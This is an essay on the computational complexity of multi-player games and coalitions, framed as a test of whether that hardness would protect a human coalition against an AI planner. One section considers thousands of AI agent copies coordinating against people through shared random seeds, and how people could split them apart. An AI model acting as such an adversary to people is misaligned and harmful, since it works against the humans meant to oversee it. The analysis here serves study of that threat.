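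On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that looks like the determinant but has no minus signs. The determinant can be computed efficiently, but according to the new proofs, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Both companies supplied Lean versions, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

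Valiant's conjecture does not settle whether P = NP, although Root.cz (2026) reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away. Such a proof would move the table's NP and PSPACE rows into the group that needs no assumption. The last two rows would still depend on their assumptions about PPAD.

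## Does a planner need an equilibrium to beat its opponents?

The hardness of computing equilibria limits a planner only if it needs an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy gives a player the highest payoff it can guarantee against any opponent, and linear programming can find such a strategy quickly. With three or more players, an equilibrium is hard to find and no longer provides this guarantee. A planner facing many opponents can instead look for the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, or try to predict its opponents and play a best response.

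### Equilibrium strategies that don't fit together

In the original depot game, a raider who goes north one night in four averages 3/4 whatever the guard does. Every equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum average payoff in this way. In equilibrium, the opponent is already playing a best response, and its gains are the player's losses, so no other strategy would hurt the player more. If such a game has several equilibria, the two players can choose different ones without losing anything. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the rules favour neither side.

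With more than two players, the others' best responses serve their own payoffs, so a change in their behaviour can hurt a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game that shows how large this harm can be. Three sellers each choose one of twelve spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock, without seeing the others' choices. Each earns the sum of the distances to the next seller clockwise and counterclockwise. If two share a spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12, and if all three share one, they earn 8 each. The payoffs always add up to 24.

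Even spacing is an equilibrium in which everyone earns 8. But there are several ways to space three sellers evenly, and each seller might compute a different one:

| | Alice | Bob | Candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that Alice computes | 12 o'clock | 4 o'clock | 8 o'clock |
| Equilibrium that Bob computes | 5 o'clock | 1 o'clock | 9 o'clock |
| Equilibrium that Candy computes | 3 o'clock | 7 o'clock | 11 o'clock |
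| Where they end up | 12 o'clock | 1 o'clock | 11 o'clock |
| Payoff | 2 | 11 | 11 |

Alice has played her part of an exact equilibrium and earned the lowest payoff the game allows. If each seller picked one of the evenly spaced arrangements at random, they would be evenly spaced one time in 72 on average. Zinkevich and colleagues calculate that when all three choose spots at random, someone earns less than 6 about 41.7% of the time.

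*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) notes that a player's payoff in an equilibrium is at least what that player could guarantee alone. But the players receive these payoffs only if they all follow the same equilibrium, and a lone planner can't ensure that they do.

### What a lone planner can compute

A planner can always play its maximin strategy, which doesn't depend on what the opponents want. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) argues that finding this strategy is as hard with many opponents as with one, because a single imaginary opponent can control all the others. The planner can use the same kind of linear program as in the depot game, with one limit for every combination of the opponents' actions. In the Lemonade Stand Game, the program has 12 probabilities and 144 limits, one for each pair of spots the rivals might choose. Choosing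 a spot at random guarantees an average payoff of 6. No strategy can guarantee more, because every spot earns 6 when the rivals stand opposite each other. When they stand anywhere else, a random spot earns more than 6 on average.

The program grows with the payoff table. Thirty opponents with two actions each would produce about a billion constraints. In a polymatrix game, however, payoffs add up across opponents, so the planner can consider each one's most harmful action separately, and sixty constraints are enough.

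The larger drawback is that the guarantee may be poor. An equal share of the lemonade trade is 8 a round, so a seller who settles for a guaranteed 6 gives up a quarter of that share. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) re-ran the first Lemonade Stand tournament with nine programs, and the one that chose spots at random finished last, averaging 6.96 a round.

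To do better, the planner has to predict its opponents. If it knows their strategies, it can treat their moves as chance events. Against a guard who stays north nine nights in ten, for example, the raider earns 0.9 by going south and 0.3 by going north. In a longer game, a single backward pass through the game tree finds the best response, however many opponents there are.

If the game has short rules but an enormous tree, the planner faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes what the opponents know and remember. Finding a best response over a limited horizon is then PSPACE-complete. Planning for one agent in this way is probably still easier than planning for a team whose members see different things, which is NEXP-complete.

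Unlike a maximin strategy, a best response can also leave a planner open to exploitation. A raider who always goes south against this guard will earn nothing once the guard notices and moves south. Brown and Sandholm warn that exploiting an opponent generally carries this risk. They also wrote in 2019 that, except in small games, existing methods needed too many observations to exploit opponents as well as people do.

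### Opponents with limited memory

Many theorems about best responses model the opponent as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states. Each state prescribes an action, and what happens in a round determines the next state. For example, a guard with two states might always go to the depot that the raider attacked the night before. The raider's best response is to alternate between the depots, which earns an average of 2 a night, compared with 3/4 in equilibrium.

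*The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) showed that a planner who knows its opponents' automata can find a best response in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is difficult if the number can grow. One reason is that the opponents' states multiply, so twenty opponents with ten states each have 10²⁰ combinations. This supports the claim that a coalition becomes safer as it grows, at least when each member needs a separate model. If the twenty are interchangeable, so that only the number of opponents in each state matters, there are about 10 million combinations.

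A single opponent can be just as difficult if the planner doesn't know which automaton it is facing. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) proved that finding a best response is then hard, and so is checking whether a given automaton is one. With 20 candidates of five states each, the planner may need to know which state each candidate would now be in to choose its next move, and there are about 10¹⁴ combinations. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time again if the number of candidates is fixed in advance. Even then, testing which candidate it faces can do the planner lasting harm. If one possible guard would respond to any raid on the north by sealing both depots forever, the raider can't safely test for that guard.

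In some games, a planner can test its opponent without a lasting penalty. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) studies a game in which two players each show one or two fingers, and one of them wins if the total is even. For every *n*, there is an automaton with roughly 2ⁿ states that beats every *n*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. The automaton first identifies its opponent and then plays optimally against it. No automaton with far fewer states can do this. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ states, so a planner needs little more than a thousand bits of memory to beat a thousand-state opponent. The planner may still lose many rounds before it identifies the opponent.

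### Opponents that no program can answer perfectly

Some strategies have a best response that no computer program can carry out. Suppose the depot game goes on forever and the raider cares only about its long-run average. The guard stands in the south and leaves the north open, so the raider can take 3 a night. On nights 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the guard also treats the raider's choice as a guess about a computer program. On the *n*-th of these nights, going north means "program number *n*, run on its own text, stops and prints 0", and going south means it doesn't. The guard keeps running all these programs in the background. If one of them stops with a result that contradicts the raider's guess, the guard moves north for good, and the raider gets at most 1 a night from then on.

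A raider who always guessed right would average 3, because the test nights become rarer and rarer. But no program can always guess right. For any program R that plays the raider, we can write a second program that simulates R against the guard, finds R's guess about the second program itself, and does the opposite. When the second program stops, it proves R wrong. Every program that plays the raider therefore averages at most 1 in the long run.

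In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) trace this idea to 1990s work by Knoblauch and by Nachbar and Zame. They prove that, for long-run averages, such a trap is possible exactly when a player's best available payoff depends on what the opponent does. The depot game meets this condition because the raider's best payoff is 1 if the guard is north and 3 if the guard is south. In rock-paper-scissors, every move can be beaten equally well, so a program that simulates its opponent can always win.

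The guard in this example gives away 3 a night to set the trap. However, Nachbar and Zame showed that strategies with no computable best response can be part of an equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. The opponent doesn't need unusual computing power, since Fortnow and Whang found a strategy of this kind that runs in polynomial time. The main limitation is that the theorems apply only to endless play. In a conflict with only a few hundred test nights, a program could store the right guesses in a table.

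### Opponents who predict the planner

So far, the opponents' strategies have not depended on what they think the planner will do. If they try to predict the planner, its model of them must include their model of the planner, which includes their view of the planner's model of them, and so on. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed the *interactive POMDP*, in which an agent has beliefs about the world and about the other agents' beliefs. To make this computable, they stop the nesting after a fixed number of levels. Even so, a planner that considers ten models of each of five agents at every level has 50³, or 125,000, chains of models after three levels.

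Players could instead start with broad beliefs about each other and learn from experience. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer for infinitely repeated games. If all players initially give some probability to the strategies the others actually use (the "grain of truth"), and all play best responses to their beliefs, they eventually reach an approximate equilibrium.

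The condition is hard to meet, because the best response to a set of possible strategies often lies outside the set. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same type, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, their best responses fall outside the set of strategies they consider possible.

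Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use. The depot game suggests why. In its equilibrium both players randomise, but a rational player randomises only if both actions seem equally good. If each player privately values the goods slightly differently, exact ties will be rare, so each will nearly always choose a particular depot with certainty. They can't both predict correctly, because one of them would then want to switch.

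Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that does contain its own best responses and includes every strategy a computer can carry out. Their construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that predicts whether a program is likely to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. A program might use the oracle to predict which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. A computer can't run the oracle exactly. It can calculate approximations that eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

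A grain of truth is still not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second player loses two rounds in three and could win every round by using the pattern. But neither player would ever experiment if both started out nearly certain that any change would earn them nothing from then on.

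Players can escape this trap with *Thompson sampling*, which means repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting as if it were true. If everyone does this, the probability that each player is close to a best response approaches 1. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which assumes players always do what looks best and so never experiment for its own sake. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracles beyond binary choices and constructs an agent that also predicts its own strategy. But convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that a planner will learn enough before a real conflict ends.

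### When the opponents are people

People are unlikely to play the equilibria of large games, because they can't compute them either, and they don't punish a planner for wrong guesses about an endless list of programs. Their beliefs about each other's beliefs may also stop nesting early, since experiments in behavioural economics suggest that people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. Littman and his co-authors developed a way to estimate this depth from past play and compute a best response. Their method explained which strategies won the 2011 Lemonade Stand competition, though the players were programs.

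Learning how particular opponents behave from limited experience is still difficult, especially if there are many of them and they change. A planner can make this easier by using cruder models. TeamUP, the program that Munoz de Cote and colleagues added to the tournament they re-ran, labels each rival as staying put, following another seller by standing opposite, or doing neither. With so few labels, it could learn within a 100-round game how rivals react. It came first, scoring 8.58 a round to the original winner EA²'s 8.46, although its designers already knew how the tournament worked and who had done well. Both programs look for a partner to stand opposite, which holds the third seller to 6 a round.

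In *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, Chapman concludes from his team's early success and later failure that a model's predictive accuracy matters more than its realism. Wrong models badly hurt his team's results when later competitions changed the game. Simpler behaviour can also do well. Before the first competition, Zinkevich found that a program that never moved beat several sophisticated ones.

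In *Coordination in Multi-Player Human-Computer Groups*, Mazliah and Gal had 56 students play against EA². EA² clearly outscored students who had practised only with other people. The difference was not statistically significant for students who had practised with other programs, but with only 12 to 19 games in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage. The students who improved most stood opposite EA² more often and left the other student out.

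People may also be able to predict the planner. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) considers a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total payoff grows. A player who reasons backwards from the end would stop immediately, but in experiments people usually continue and earn more. An AI that stops immediately would therefore do worse than an average person. If it continues, a person who can read its code can work out when to stop and finish ahead of it. The proof assumes that the person has access to the AI's strategy and that the AI can't predict the person in return, and Ismail acknowledges that the result fails if either assumption is dropped.

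## Does the hardness fall on the lone planner or on the coalition against it?

A lone planner that only wants a guaranteed payoff can find its maximin strategy by linear programming, if the payoff table is small enough to write down. If its opponents have to choose separately, planning their side of the same game can be much harder, and even their best plan may do badly.

How badly the hardness affects a coalition depends on what its members can share. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares three cases. In the first, members can talk before and during the game. In the second, they can agree beforehand on several plans and a secret random signal to choose between them, but they can't talk once play begins. In the third, they have no common signal, so each member randomises alone. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997)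 introduced the problem of members who randomise alone. The most that such a coalition can guarantee is its *team-maxmin* value.

### What a shared coin is worth

Suppose a lone player and each of the *n* members of a coalition pick 0 or 1 without seeing each other's picks. The coalition wins if its members all pick the same number and the lone player picks the other.

If the members can see a coin that the lone player can't, they can all pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. The members then win half the time, whatever the lone player does. They can't guarantee more, because the lone player can choose by tossing its own coin, and then even members who always agree will differ from it only half the time.

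Without a shared coin, let *pᵢ* be the probability that member *i* picks 1. The coalition wins with probability

The value is *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₙ* if the lone player picks 0, and (1 − *p*₁) · (1 − *p*₂) · … · (1 − *pₙ*) if it picks 1.

A lone player who knows these odds will make the pick that leaves the coalition the smaller chance. The product of the two chances has *n* factors of the form *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), each at most 1/4. The product is therefore at most 4^(−*n*), so the smaller chance is at most 2^(−*n*). The members reach this limit if they all toss fair coins. Ten members then win one round in 1,024, and a hundred win about one in 10³⁰.

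Nobody needs a computer to find any of these strategies. The coalition does badly because its members can't coordinate their random choices, and each new member makes this worse. In this game, a coalition becomes less safe as it grows, which is the opposite of the fourth premise of the argument under test.

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) analysed a version with *m* options instead of two. They proved that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, lacking a shared signal can divide a coalition's guaranteed payoff by as much as *m*^(*n*−1), but no more. To prove the upper limit, they turned any plan with a shared signal into separate strategies. One member keeps the probabilities it had under the shared plan, and each of the others chooses with equal probability among the actions it would sometimes have used.

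Such large losses may be unusual. When Basilico and colleagues filled payoff tables with random numbers, a shared signal raised the guaranteed payoff of a two-member coalition by only about 15% in large games. The average benefit was still small with four members. Random tables seldom make the coalition's whole payoff depend on perfect agreement, but a lone player who could influence which game was played might look for one that does.

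The 2^(−*n*) limit also assumes that the lone player knows the members' odds. If the lone player tosses a coin, members who have agreed always to pick 0 will win half the time. If it learns of their agreement, they will never win.

Talking during play helps even more than a shared coin if some member sees something useful. In a version of an example by Celli and Gatti, ten members play the number game after the lone player has chosen, and an eleventh member, a lookout, has seen the lone player's pick.

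| What the ten members and the lookout can share | Chance of winning that they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Messages during play | 1 |
| A random signal before play | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 1/1,024 |

### Finding the coalition's best plan

A coalition's best strategy is also easiest to compute when its members can talk freely. Celli and Gatti merge the members into a single player who knows everything that any of them has seen or done. They can then use the sequence form to find this strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, however many members there are.

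If the members can only agree on a plan and a signal beforehand, finding the best plan is NP-hard, even for two members. It stays hard if they know the lone player's exact strategy. To see why, suppose they know the lone player will pick a condition at random from a long list, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The first member sees the condition and names one of its variables. The second member sees only that variable and answers "true" or "false", and the coalition wins if the answer satisfies the condition.

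The second member has to give the same answer for *x* whichever condition it came from. The best plan is therefore a setting of the variables that satisfies as many conditions as possible, which is NP-hard to find. If the first member could tell the second which condition it had seen, they would win every time.

Getting close to the best plan is hard too. Celli and Gatti show that for trees up to 3*h* moves deep, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than (7/8)^*h* of the best possible payoff, unless P = NP. At a depth of 30 moves, that is about 26%. The lone player doesn't face this difficulty when finding a best response to strategies it knows.

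These are worst cases, and Celli and Gatti's algorithm often does well. It starts with a single joint plan, works out how the lone player would respond, and adds the joint plan that does best against that response to its list. It then finds the best mixture of the listed plans and repeats the process until no new plan would help. The list can stay short because at least one best mixture uses no more plans than the lone player has sequences of moves.

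In tests with two-member coalitions and a one-hour limit, the algorithm for members who cannot talk during play solved random games with more than 2,000 possible endings. The method for members who can talk solved games with more than 16,000, which is about three more moves if each move has two options. In games of up to ten moves, the two took about the same time, even though only the problem without talking is NP-hard. In the random games with about 2,000 endings, talking during play less than doubled the coalition's payoff on average, although in theory it could multiply the payoff by 45.

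### Punishing a lone player

Members who randomise independently can't use linear programming, because their probability of playing a given combination is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two members play the number game, but winning with 1 is worth 2 instead of 1. If each picks 0 with probability *p*, the coalition averages *p*² when the lone player picks 1 and 2(1 − *p*)² when the lone player picks 0. These are equal at *p* = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which guarantees an average of about 0.34. With a shared signal, the members could both pick 0 two-thirds of the time and both pick 1 otherwise, which guarantees an average of about 0.67.

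The same calculation determines how severely a group can punish someone who breaks an agreement. According to a family of results called the folk theorem, players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any arrangement that gives everyone more than their *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on them by randomising independently. They sustain it by threatening to hold anyone who breaks it to that payoff from then on. The list of everyone's minmax payoffs is the game's *threat point*.

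With two players, a linear program can compute the threat point. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that with three players it is NP-hard to compute, even approximately. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Two punishers each name a node and a colour, and the player they are punishing guesses which node one of them has named. That player earns 1 for a correct guess, and also earns 1 if the punishers contradict each other by giving one node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour.

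If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can agree on it and each pick a node at random. They then never contradict each other, so the punished player earns only 1/*n* on average in a network of *n* nodes. If no valid colouring exists, the punishers must either sometimes contradict each other or favour some nodes, which makes guessing easier. The punished player can then earn at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). Computing the minmax payoff accurately would therefore show whether the network can be coloured.

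The gap between the two cases may be only 1/30,000 for a network of 100 nodes, so a group that ignored it would still punish the player almost as hard as possible. In *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008) showed that the problem remains NP-hard when the allowed error shrinks much more slowly as the game grows. For a fixed error, they gave a quasipolynomial algorithm and left open whether a polynomial one exists. Basilico and colleagues calculate that for a group of two, with ten actions each and an error of 0.1, this kind of method would have to try more than 2⁸⁷ combinations.

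General-purpose optimisation software did much better in their tests on random games. Within an hour, it found exact solutions for two members with up to about 15 actions each, but for three or four members it could handle only five actions each. It found good approximate solutions for two members with up to 130 actions each, a game with more than two million outcomes. A simpler method, which uses linear programming to improve one member's strategy at a time, handled every game they tried and came very close to the software's results for two members.

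A coalition that improves one strategy at a time can get stuck, as the number game shows. If all the members and the lone player pick 0, no member can help by switching alone, because the members would then disagree. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the coalition never wins. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that no equilibrium is better for the members than the team-maxmin one, and that the worst may be much worse. So computing just any equilibrium may gain the coalition very little.

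The group's task also gets harder as the lone player gains actions. Hansen and colleagues show that if the lone player has *k* actions, each punisher needs at most *k* of its own. Two punishers with 1,000 actions each would have about 2.5 × 10¹¹ pairs of action sets to consider against a lone player with two actions, and about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ against one with three.

Groups can't in general avoid this difficulty by choosing an arrangement that needs no precise threat. Borgs and colleagues prove that finding any equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game with three or more players is also hard, unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem quickly. Their proof adds a player called the "kibitzer" to an ordinary game. The kibitzer points to one of the other players, suggests a different action, and earns whatever that player would have gained by following the advice. The others can keep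 the kibitzer from profiting only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Threats are easier to compute in anonymous games with few actions.

A secret shared signal removes the difficulty in the colouring game. Each time, the punishers can use it to name the same random node and colour as each other. They then never contradict each other, whether or not the network can be coloured, and the punished player still earns only 1/*n*.

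*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) shows how a group can create such a signal while its target listens. The players follow an agreed sequence of actions until somebody deviates. The others then use public-key encryption to exchange a secret random number through their moves, which lets them coordinate the punishment. Such an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. The proof assumes no player can break the encryption, so here computational hardness protects the coalition. A lone player who could break it would know each punishment in advance.

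### The cost of forming a coalition

The discussion so far has assumed that the coalition already exists, but people first have to decide who will work with whom. Three people can divide themselves in five ways: all together, all apart, or as a pair and one person alone, which can happen in three ways. Ten people can do it in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 5 × 10¹³.

Finding the best way to divide people into groups is NP-hard in general. Suppose a group achieves something only if it is a trio whose members all get along. The best division of 300 people would then show whether they can form 100 such trios, and deciding this for any number of people is a standard NP-complete problem. Small cases are manageable, because a program that builds up the answer from smaller groups needs about 3ⁿ steps for n people, which is 59,049 for ten people and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

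The difficulty of finding the best way to divide people into groups falls on the coalition. A lone planner has nobody to recruit, although it might have to work out which opponents to bribe or turn against each other. But people facing a common opponent may not need to search for the best division. If merging two groups never makes them less effective, no division does better than everyone joining together.

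The greater obstacle is often that potential members are rivals. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* describes how, in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. They gave little detail about how a slowdown would work, and the companies went on training new models. Each company might prefer a general slowdown to a race but still be unwilling to slow down first. The models above leave this problem out because they assume that all members of a coalition want the same thing.

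### What people can prepare

People who do want the same thing are rarely limited to choosing at random independently of one another. They have telephones, meetings and chains of command, which bring them closer to acting as a single player, the easiest case to plan for. They can also prepare for losing contact, as when a family agrees to meet at the town hall if the phones fail or a military unit carries sealed orders. These plans don't have to be the best possible, and they can be worked out long before anyone needs them.

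A shared coin also takes little effort to set up. One person can toss a coin a hundred times and give every member a copy of the results. In the number game, this list would let the members win about half of the next hundred rounds without communicating further.

The page has to stay secret, though. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking it, it leaks about 10% of the time with ten members and 63% with a hundred. A lone player who has the page wins every round, so the group of a hundred would win about 18% of rounds on average, compared with 45% for the group of ten. Larger coalitions also have more messages to protect and more people who might be deceived or bribed. An opponent that can intercept messages or impersonate members could push the coalition's members back towards acting separately without having to solve any hard planning problem.

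### Many copies of one AI

An AI may not be a lone player either. Murgia reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its claimed solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If thousands of agents acted against a human coalition, they would have coordination problems of their own.

Copies of the same program have some advantages over people. If they all start a random-number generator from the same secret seed, they get the same "random" numbers, so they can make the same random choice without communicating. They can also work out what another copy would do in a situation by considering what they would do themselves.

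But identical copies working in different places observe different things, and Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for agents in that position is NEXP-complete. The copies can avoid this problem by sharing everything they observe, if they have time. If each of 10,000 agents wrote a 1,000-word report every hour, each agent would have 10 million words to read every hour. They would probably have to rely on summaries, which leave things out. A central planner could instead collect the reports and send out orders. The agents would then be more like one player, but the system would depend on that planner and its connections.

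*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium depends on whether each side acts as one player. The paper covers games between two sides with exactly opposed interests, where the players on each side randomise independently.

| Independent players | Difficulty | Accuracy at which it is hard |
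|---|---|---|
| One against one | polynomial time | none |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | error shrinks exponentially as the game grows |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | error shrinks only polynomially |

CLS is a class of PPAD problems whose solutions can also be reached by a series of small improvements. When several players face one opponent, finding an equilibrium is hard only if extreme accuracy is required. According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), an algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of such a game in time polynomial in its size and in 1/ε. With two independent players on each side, no algorithm can do this unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

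Two players per side are enough to make the problem hard because their payoffs contain products of teammates' probabilities. Anagnostides and colleagues use these products to build logic gates, much as earlier proofs did for players with unrelated goals. Their first construction multiplies three teammates' probabilities, so it needs three players per side. They reduce this to two by replacing each curve with many short straight lines and adding variables that select the right line. They leave open whether the problem stays hard for a fixed error such as 0.01.

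An AI that splits into copies acting independently therefore loses the advantage of being able to find its best guaranteed payoff with a linear program, because it now has to solve a team-maxmin problem. Human opponents could try to force this on it by cutting the links between copies or finding out their shared seed. If the copies stay connected and the people don't, the AI still has the easier problem to solve.

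## Why can many hard games be played well anyway?

The hardness theorems don't show how often hard games arise or how much a player loses by using an imperfect strategy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems, because they would only need better heuristics than people have. Programs already play many games well even though solving those games exactly is infeasible. Some of these games are easier than the worst case, and for others good approximations are enough. Most of the methods these programs use have firm guarantees for two players with directly opposed goals, but much weaker ones for more players.

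### How common are hard games?

In *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) filled the payoff tables of two players, Alice and Bob, with independent random numbers. If each player has *n* actions, any one of Alice's actions has a 1/*n* chance of being her best response to a particular action of Bob's, and the same holds for Bob. A pair of actions is a pure equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, which has probability 1/*n*². There are *n*² pairs, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, though about 37% of large random games have none.

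Equilibria in which each player mixes two actions are more plentiful. Suppose Alice mixes two particular actions, and we plot each of Bob's actions as a point whose coordinates are his payoffs against those two. Two of Bob's actions can both be best responses to the same mixture only if they are neighbouring corners on the upper right edge of this cloud of points. If payoffs are drawn uniformly at random from an interval, the number of such pairs grows like log *n*, and the expected number of these equilibria grows like (log *n*)². Bárány and colleagues proved that at least one exists with probability at least 1 − O(1/log *n*). A program that tries single actions and then pairs usually finishes in little more than *n*³ steps.

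This does not prove that random games take polynomial time on average. When the search fails, the program falls back on the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a path-following method from 1964 whose best known time limit is about 2.598ⁿ steps. The failure rate shrinks only like 1/log *n*, which is far too slow to offset that. The question stayed open for 20 years until *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) settled most of it for games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. In these games, any outcome that pays both players 1 is an equilibrium. With ten actions each and payoffs decided by fair coin tosses, the chance that no outcome pays both players 1 is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so the slow fallback almost never runs. When 1s are rarer, the algorithm looks for cycles in which each action is a winning reply to the one before. The proof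 has gaps where the chance of a 1 is close to 1/*n* or 1/√*n*, and the problem is still open for payoffs drawn from a continuous range.

Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so tests on games with more structure are also informative. *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) uses a public collection of game generators that includes price competition, wars of attrition and games on networks. Its program tries small sets of actions first and skips any action that another one always beats. On two-player games with 300 actions each, the program had a lower median running time than the Lemke–Howson algorithm for every type of game reported. In many types, more than half the games had a pure equilibrium, which the program finds almost at once. Porter and colleagues attribute the program's success partly to the kinds of games that interest researchers.

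The program did worst on games in which one player's gain was usually the other's loss. When the two players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.9, neither method solved a single game within 30 minutes. As the correlation falls, equilibria become rarer and tend to use about half of each player's actions, and there are more sets of actions of that size than of any other.

An approximation may be enough here, though. If the two players' payoffs always sum to within δ of zero, a planner can treat the game as exactly zero-sum and solve it by linear programming. Neither player could then gain more than 2δ by switching strategies, because this simplification changes the value of each strategy by at most δ.

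### Adding noise to a hard game

Hard games may become easy when their numbers are changed slightly, as hard linear programs do. The popular simplex method takes exponential time on some specially built linear programs, but Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that it takes polynomial time on average after a little random noise is added to the numbers. This approach, called *smoothed analysis*, considers the worst possible problem but averages over the noise. According to Chen and colleagues, people at talks on the subject most often asked whether the same would hold for the Lemke–Howson algorithm.

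Chen and colleagues showed that adding very small random noise to a game's payoffs does not make an equilibrium easy to find, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve every PPAD problem quickly. An equilibrium of the slightly altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and they had proved that accurate approximations are hard to find. They still expected the problem to become easy with noise of a fixed size, which doesn't shrink as the game grows.

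Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) disproved this too, in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*. They replace each action of a hard game with a large block of copies. If both players spread their choices over many copies, the noise averages out and the original payoffs still determine how they should play. But noise also makes a few copies unusually profitable, and players might concentrate on those. Boodaghians and colleagues therefore add a random zero-sum game in which a player who favours a few actions is easy to exploit. With high probability, every equilibrium is then well spread and gives an accurate approximate equilibrium of the original game.

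A hard game can therefore stay hard when its payoffs change slightly. This weakens the suggestion that real players would avoid the hardness because real payoffs are never exact. It doesn't make rough answers hard to find, because the quasipolynomial method for approximate equilibria also works on these games. And it doesn't show that real conflicts resemble the construction.

Weakening the definition of equilibrium can help more than adding noise. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) requires only that players can't gain by switching to strategies that are spread over enough actions. With 1,000 actions, for example, the rule might ignore any strategy that plays a single action more than 10% of the time. A randomised algorithm can find the weak version of this equilibrium in time that doesn't depend on the number of actions, as long as the required spread is a fixed share of the actions and the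 accuracy is fixed. If the accuracy must improve as the game grows, the problem can be PPAD-hard again.

### Games with helpful structure

Some large games are easy because whenever one player gains by switching, a single shared quantity changes by the same amount. Suppose six drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's travel time equals the number of drivers on the same road. The shared quantity is the sum 1 + 2 + … + *k* for a road with *k* drivers, added across both roads. With all six on one road, it is 21. When one driver moves to the empty road, that driver's time falls from 6 to 1 and the quantity falls by the same amount, to 16. The next two moves lower it to 13 and then 12, leaving three drivers on each road, and nobody can save time by switching.

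Such a game is a *potential game*. If players switch to better strategies one at a time, they always reach a pure equilibrium, although with many players this may take exponentially many switches. They can reach an approximate equilibrium sooner. If all players share one payoff between 0 and 1, as teammates do, and switch only when it gains more than 0.01, they stop after at most 100 switches. They may still end up at a poor equilibrium, as in the number game in the previous section.

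Polymatrix games, which consist of separate two-player contests, can also be easy. In a *zero-sum polymatrix game*, everyone's payoffs always add up to zero. Let *wᵢ* be the most that player *i* could earn against the others' current strategies. A linear program can then

minimise *w*₁ + … + *wₙ*, subject to *wᵢ* ≥ player *i*'s payoff from each of its actions.

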